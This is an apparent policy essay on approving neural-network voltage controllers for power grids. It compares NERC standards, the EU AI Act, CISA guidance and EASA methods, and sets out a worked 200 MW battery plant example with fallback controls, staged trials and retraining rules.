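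The nearest thing to an approval process is PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in *Order No. 837* (2017). It covers remedial action schemes, automatic systems that detect a particular emergency and respond in a prearranged way. For example, if a power station has two lines to the grid and neither can carry its full output alone, a scheme might cut the station's output whenever one line fails.

NERC's standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner of a new scheme to describe it to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The coordinator has four months to review the scheme, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer because it has a wide view of the grid and is less likely than the other parties to have a business interest in the scheme.

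After approval, planners re-examine each scheme at least every five years, and owners test it every six years, or every twelve if its failure could cause only limited harm. When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened.

This review process is a good model for learned controllers, but parts of it fit them badly. The reviewer's checklist covers two kinds of incorrect operation: acting when the scheme shouldn't, and failing to act when it should. A neural network can also act at the right moment but by the wrong amount. Most owners must show that the grid would stay stable if any single component of the scheme malfunctioned, but a neural network can give a bad command while all its components are working.

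Retraining is even harder to classify. Changing a scheme's logic requires a new approval unless the change only corrects an error, while changing a trigger level, such as from 1,000 to 1,100 amps, does not. A vendor could describe almost any retraining as correcting an error. If the coordinator disagreed, each new version might wait four months for review, which would rule out monthly retraining.

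The standard would also not cover many learned controllers. NERC's glossary excludes ordinary generator controls, including voltage regulation, from its definition of a remedial action scheme. A voltage controller inside one battery plant would probably fall under that exclusion.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | An agent that automatically switches lines or sheds load in defined emergencies | Voltage control inside one plant, and advice to an operator |
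| FAC-002 (connection studies) | A new plant, or a change that the planning coordinator has listed as needing study | Retraining, if the coordinator has not listed it |
| MOD-026-2 (models) | A model that does not match the plant's measured response | Behaviour that no recorded disturbance has triggered |
| PRC-029-1 (ride-through) | A trip or slow recovery during a real fault | A flaw that has not yet caused one |
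| CIP standards (security) | Tampering, poor access control and risky suppliers | An untampered network that makes a bad decision |

An owner could therefore use a software update to replace a plant's conventional voltage controller with a neural network. The owner would have to report the changed model, but the planning coordinator's list would determine whether anyone studied the change before it took effect.

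### Would Europe's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Their providers must manage risks, document the systems and their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and robust. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

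The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

It is unclear which grid controllers the high-risk category covers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes narrow criteria. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes tools that only optimise performance or cost. The user must also be an organisation that a government has designated as a "critical entity", so the same controller could be high-risk at one company's battery plant and unregulated at another's.

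Another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, reads the test for a safety component more broadly. Its *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two ways a system can qualify: by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. A voltage controller meant only to reduce losses could qualify in the second way if a malfunction would endanger people or property.

The electricity examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle whether a learned grid controller is high-risk, because none is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. A tool that forecasts grid imbalances is also not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that the tool's errors could affect stability.

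The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. This is the closest comparison for a learned controller that adjusts grid voltage, and it suggests that such a controller should be high-risk too. That is only an inference from a draft, and the guidelines would not bind the courts even in final form.

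McCann FitzGerald notes that a system in use before December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers therefore have a reason to install systems early and to describe each retraining as minor.

### What does official guidance recommend?

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to test on separate equipment first, including hardware-in-the-loop rigs, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. It also advises vendors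 to tell customers about any signs that a product can take inappropriate action.

Most of this advice is sensible, but it is all voluntary and sets no numerical requirements for a controller to meet. CISA and its partners also concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control.

Equipment suppliers have proposed a firmer rule, a "bright line" against letting generative AI control high-consequence systems autonomously. Their briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), came from a working group at the International Society of Automation and is not the society's official position. The suppliers object that generative models can respond differently to the same input. They regard other machine learning as more acceptable because it can be deterministic.

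That line suits language models but not a neural voltage controller, which can be deterministic and still hard to predict. The briefing's other idea is more useful here. Engineers have sometimes surrounded complex digital equipment with a simpler logic device that they could test fully, and a learned controller could be wrapped the same way.

### Cognito: grading uses by consequence

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), written specifically for electric utilities, has five steps: finding a business need, choosing a use of AI, assessing readiness, planning the project and selecting safeguards. A catalogue lists each use with ratings for the harm its failure could cause and the maturity of the technology.

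| Consequence | Example from the catalogue | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Ready now |
| Moderate | Forecasting demand and renewable output | Ready now |
| High | Coordinating thousands of small generators and batteries | Ready now |
| Highest | Autonomous real-time control of the grid | Future state |

The grades depend largely on how much time people have to catch a mistake. They have several chances to correct an error in a day-ahead forecast, but none when a system controls the grid autonomously. For the highest grade, the workbook requires "extensive validation and fail-safe architectures" before any deployment.

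Utilities also score nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and add the scores. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk. A failure that scored 5 each for lost service, outage length and danger to people, and 0 for everything else, would total 15 and count as low risk. In practice, such a failure would also cost money and damage the utility's reputation, which would raise the total, but a threat to life should count as serious without those extra points.

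The score also covers only one utility's use of a system. It doesn't rise when a hundred other utilities install the same neural network, which is when a shared flaw becomes dangerous.

Cognito includes good questions about safeguards, such as how operators will take over, what triggers retraining and who can approve a changed model. Jones and colleagues describe the safeguards step as a set of questions, not a compliance checklist. These questions can help a utility decide whether to propose a learned controller, but a grid operator would need stricter requirements to decide whether to accept one.

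### How does aviation approve learned software?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs before they enter service, is developing a scheme with more detailed requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes its approach to AI as risk-based and covering a system's whole life. EASA invited comments on its proposed specifications, which respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

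The method comes from an earlier EASA concept paper on machine learning. An applicant defines the conditions in which the software will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and documents the training. The applicant then tests the trained model on separate data, and tests it again on the computer that will run it, because converting a model for different hardware can change its outputs. The approval applies to a model whose parameters are fixed.

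Each step produces evidence that a regulator can reject, which makes the scheme more useful to a grid operator than Cognito. But Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposed specifications cover only software that assists people or works with them as a team, with a second proposal to follow for each branch of aviation. That scope would exclude a voltage controller that makes ten decisions a second without a human teammate.

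Grids also change more than aircraft do. A new transmission line or a neighbouring solar plant can alter how voltage responds to a controller's commands, even if the controller stays the same. Approval should therefore state the grid conditions it covers and lapse when the grid no longer meets them.

### Eight demands from the inverter record

Past failures suggest what approval of a learned grid controller should require. The table lists each failure with evidence that would have exposed it, or at least made it much easier to find.

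| Past failure | Evidence that would have exposed it | Demand on a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plants stopped their current below 0.9 per unit (Blue Cut and later events) | A statement of what the inverter does at each voltage | Stated operating limits, and a defined response outside them |
| Inverters misread frequency after a phase jump (Blue Cut) | A waveform test using the real measurement code | A testable model containing the exact trained network and its measurement code |
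| Wind turbines shut down after several dips (South Australia) | A test with a long series of dips | Repeated-fault tests that vary the number and timing of faults |
| Investigators could not see what inverters did during faults (Blue Cut, Odessa) | Waveforms from inside the plant | Fast recording of inputs, commands and software version |
| A wind farm's voltage control became unstable on a weakened network (Hornsea One) | Trials at low output under weak-grid conditions | Staged increases in megawatts |
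| Settings on site differed from the records (Utah) | A comparison of the installed settings with the approved ones | Re-approval after retraining, and a check of the installed file |
| Nine Texas solar plants lost output in both 2021 and 2022 | Prompt warnings about known causes, with a check on repairs | Fleet-wide event reports |
| Old plants kept flaws that manufacturers could already correct (Utah) | A register of unrepaired units | Deadlines for units already installed |

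Investigators wrote each row of this list after a failure, but a neural network may fail in a way that no inverter has. The tests should therefore also include random conditions and an active search for conditions that make the controller fail. The staged increases limit how much power can be affected by a failure that the tests miss.

### Should the approver look at the training?

Operators largely accepted behaviour tests as enough for inverters, and manufacturers can argue that they are enough for learned controllers too. Inspecting how a learned controller was trained could expose trade secrets and might reveal little about how it will respond.

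The argument is right that the final decision should rest on behaviour, but it leaves out how testers choose what to test. In South Australia, the operator had little reason to simulate a series of dips. It would have known to do so if the manufacturers had given it one sentence about the limit on repeated dips.

A learned controller's reward can be just as informative. If the reward penalises high current without forbidding it, testers know to look for cases where the network allows high current to improve voltage. The range of the training data shows them which conditions the network has not been trained on. An approver could therefore ask for the reward, the range of training conditions, the simulator's known errors and any failures the developer has seen. The developer could withhold the raw data and training code, and the approver could keep what it receives confidential.

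EASA's method goes further and treats training data quality as evidence in its own right. This suits a system that recognises runways in photographs, because the data largely define the task. It is less suited to reinforcement learning on a simulated grid, where the simulator's accuracy matters more.

### A 200 MW battery plant: the application

Suppose a developer wants to use a neural network to control voltage at a 200 MW battery plant. The neural network reads the plant's measurements and sets the inverters' reactive power ten times a second. The plant can absorb or supply up to 66 megavars. The figures in this example, including the pass and fail criteria, are illustrative.

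The change in voltage at the plant's grid connection is roughly

change in voltage (per unit) = change in reactive power ÷ short-circuit strength of the grid

Short-circuit strength, in megavolt-amperes, measures how firmly the grid holds its voltage. The developer states that the controller will work at strengths of 1,000 or more. At 1,000, if the controller swung from absorbing 66 megavars to supplying 66, the voltage would rise by 0.13 per unit, which could take it from normal to well above the permitted range.

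The developer therefore adds two conventional parts, a fallback controller and a limiter. The fallback is a droop rule, which sets reactive power in proportion to the voltage error. The limiter keeps the neural network's command within 20 megavars of what the droop rule would choose. Whatever the neural network outputs, it can shift the voltage by only about 0.02 per unit from where the fallback would have put it, and switching to the fallback changes reactive power by at most 20 megavars. These two parts are an example of the suppliers' wrapper, and the approver can check them without understanding the neural network.

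The inverters' own conventional code still handles current limits and ride-through. The application includes a sealed model of the complete controller, the training information, and a digital fingerprint of the network file, so that anyone can later confirm which version is running.

### Laboratory tests

The developer connects the real controller to a simulated grid and runs these tests under the approver's supervision.

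| Test | Pass (illustrative) | Fail (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | A proof that no input produces a command beyond 66 megavars or more than 20 from the fallback's | A counterexample, or a verifier result of "unknown" |
| Model match | The sealed model and the real controller agree within 0.5 megavars on 10,000 recorded inputs | Any larger difference |
| Repeated faults | The plant stays connected and recovers within a second in 3,000 random series of one to six dips | One trip or late recovery that the controller caused |
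| False readings | The fallback takes over within 0.2 seconds when a sensor freezes or gives an impossible value | A later handover, or none |
| Weak grid | At a strength of 1,000, each voltage swing is at most half the size of the one before | Swings that persist or grow |
| Handover | The plant switches 1,000 times between network and fallback without a step above 20 megavars | A larger step, or rapid switching back and forth |
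| Usefulness | The average voltage error is at least 10% lower than the fallback's | A smaller improvement |

If each series of dips lasts two minutes, the 3,000 series take 100 hours. Completing them without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 0.1% for faults like those on the rig. The inverters' own code handles each dip, but the learned controller's first commands afterwards still matter. At one Odessa plant, the inverters followed an outdated command after the fault and pushed the voltage higher.

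The usefulness test belongs in a safety approval because a learned controller that is no better than a droop rule adds risk without any benefit. CISA and its partners also advise owners to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs.

### Approval first, or a pilot first?

Developers may object that nobody can prove a controller safe before it has run on a real grid, and may prefer to start with supervised pilots and write the rules after gaining some experience. The EU is providing for such trials through regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI systems), and each member state should have at least one operating by August 2027.

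Grid operators have reason to doubt that human supervision is an adequate safeguard. Nobody can approve ten commands a second, and a person watching a screen would see an oscillation only after it had started. Solar inverters also had, in effect, a very large pilot, with thousands of megawatts in service before anyone studied their behaviour closely.

A pilot with a fixed power limit addresses both sides' concerns. The approver can use the limiter to calculate the worst the controller could do at 20 MW. Before the trial begins, it has to decide only whether that outcome is acceptable, not whether the controller is safe at 200 MW.

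| Stage | Inverters following the network | Largest departure from the fallback | Largest voltage shift on a weak grid | Illustrative minimum before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | None | None | 3 months |
| First trial | 20 MW | 2 megavars | 0.002 per unit | 3 months and 3 grid faults |
| Second trial | 60 MW | 6 megavars | 0.006 per unit | 6 months and 5 grid faults |
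| Third trial | 120 MW | 12 megavars | 0.012 per unit | 6 months and 5 grid faults |
| Full authority | 200 MW | 20 megavars | 0.020 per unit | Not applicable |

Shadow running can reveal strange commands and bad sensor data, but not an instability like Hornsea One's, because the controller's commands don't affect the voltage it measures next. That feedback is present only in the trials with real inverters.

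The plant moves up a stage if it has recorded enough faults, every recovery met the deadline and the sealed model reproduced each response. If an oscillation grows, a handover fails or the controller causes a trip, all the inverters return to the fallback. The developer must explain the failure before restarting at the previous stage. If the developer can't find the cause, the application fails.

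The plant reaches full authority after at least 18 months, by which time it may have recorded only 13 faults with the network in control. Handling all 13 correctly is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 21%, so the trials provide very little evidence about rare failures. They can reveal common problems with little harm, and the limiter stays in place afterwards because rare failures remain possible.

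A developer that finds full authority over 20 of 66 megavars too restrictive could apply for a wider limit later, using the plant's own recordings as evidence. If the network's benefits depend on large departures from the droop rule, the approver should see that evidence before allowing those departures.

### What happens after retraining?

A year later, a solar plant opens nearby and the vendor retrains the network. The approver treats the retrained network as a new version, so the vendor repeats the laboratory tests and runs the old and new versions on every fault the plant has recorded.

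If the new version passes and its commands never differ from the old one's by more than 2 megavars, it could start at 60 MW and return to full authority after a month. Otherwise it goes back to shadow running. (The 2-megavar limit is illustrative too, and it says nothing about conditions that the recordings don't contain.)

Vendors can fairly object that slow approval delays repairs, as a year of trials would have delayed the Blue Cut timer fix. But if a learned controller has a fallback, the owner can switch to the fallback droop rule at once, without anyone's permission, and keep the plant in service while the vendor works on the neural network.

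This process would still make monthly retraining impractical, but a controller that needs retraining every month probably depends too heavily on recent conditions. The approver could allow some routine adjustments in advance, much as PRC-012-2 lets owners change a trigger level. For example, the vendor might adjust the target voltage within an approved range without changing the network's parameters.

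### From one plant to a fleet

If ten plants each run the first trial with 20 MW, the same learned controller operates 200 MW, the equivalent of a full plant. An approver that examined the plants one at a time would approve this total without noticing. The stages should therefore apply to the total capacity that each version of the controller operates on a grid, as well as to each plant.

Fourteen of these plants would have a combined capacity of 2,800 MW, slightly more than the largest sudden loss that western planners normally prepared for. A bad voltage command wouldn't necessarily disconnect them all, but before approving the fourteenth plant, planners should simulate that case or require some of the plants to use a different controller.

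Counting by version would also stop many small units with identical settings from escaping the rules, as size thresholds allow. A vendor that sold a controller for use in 500 batteries of 2 MW each would need the same approval as one that sold it for use in five plants of 200 MW each.

Fleet-wide reporting has to be fast. PRC-012-2 gives owners 120 days to analyse an incident. At 15 faults a year, each of the other plants with the same network would go through about five more faults in that time. A better rule would require a short notice to all users within a week, even if nobody yet knew the cause, and leave the full analysis until later. The vendor should send the notice, with a copy to the reliability coordinator, because the vendor knows who has each version.

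Some learned controllers may already be in service when such rules start, and their owners will want an exemption, as the owners of old solar plants did. Many of those owners had a good argument, because their plants would have needed new hardware to comply. That argument doesn't apply to a plant that can return to a conventional controller. Its owner could have, say, a year to register the learned controller, add recording equipment and pass the tests. If the owner missed the deadline, the plant would have to run on the conventional controller. The EU's open-ended exemption for existing systems is therefore more lenient than it needs to be.

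### Who pays, and who is liable?

The vendor should pay for the laboratory tests of each controller version and recover the cost through its price, so that the plants using that version share the cost. If the tests cost $2 million, that is $10 per kilowatt for a single 200 MW plant, but only 50 cents per kilowatt if 20 such plants share the results. Each owner should pay for the recorders and trials at its own site.

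The first owners would still bear more than their share of the burden, because later owners benefit from their trials. If better voltage control saves the grid operator money, the operator could pay owners for the service under contract, as Great Britain does for some grid-forming plants. An operator that expects no saving has little reason to accept the extra risk.

Liability is harder to divide. The suppliers' briefing notes that infrastructure regulators can typically bind the owners of equipment but not its manufacturers. Under PRC-029-1, an owner is responsible if its plant fails to ride through a fault, even if the cause is in a sealed neural network the owner could not have inspected. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places duties directly on the providers of AI systems as well as on their users.

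A plant's owner should remain responsible to the regulator, even for flaws it had no means of finding, and recover its losses from the vendor by contract. Owners can reasonably object to this, but if the regulator excused them, it could hold nobody responsible for the plant's behaviour. The contract could make the vendor liable for undisclosed behaviour, such as a hidden limit or a failure seen in training, and for installing a version that the approver had not accepted.

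Contracts don't help if the vendor disappears, as some inverter manufacturers had by the time of the Blue Cut fire. The owner should therefore hold a copy of the approved network, its model and its test results, and be able to run the fallback without the vendor's help.

Grid operators worry instead that approving a controller will make them responsible for it. Responsibility should be divided, because an operator that fears blame for every failure will refuse everything, while one that bears no responsibility may approve any controller with the right paperwork. The owner should remain responsible if the plant fails after approval, and the operator should be responsible for carrying out the review properly and acting on the warnings it receives.
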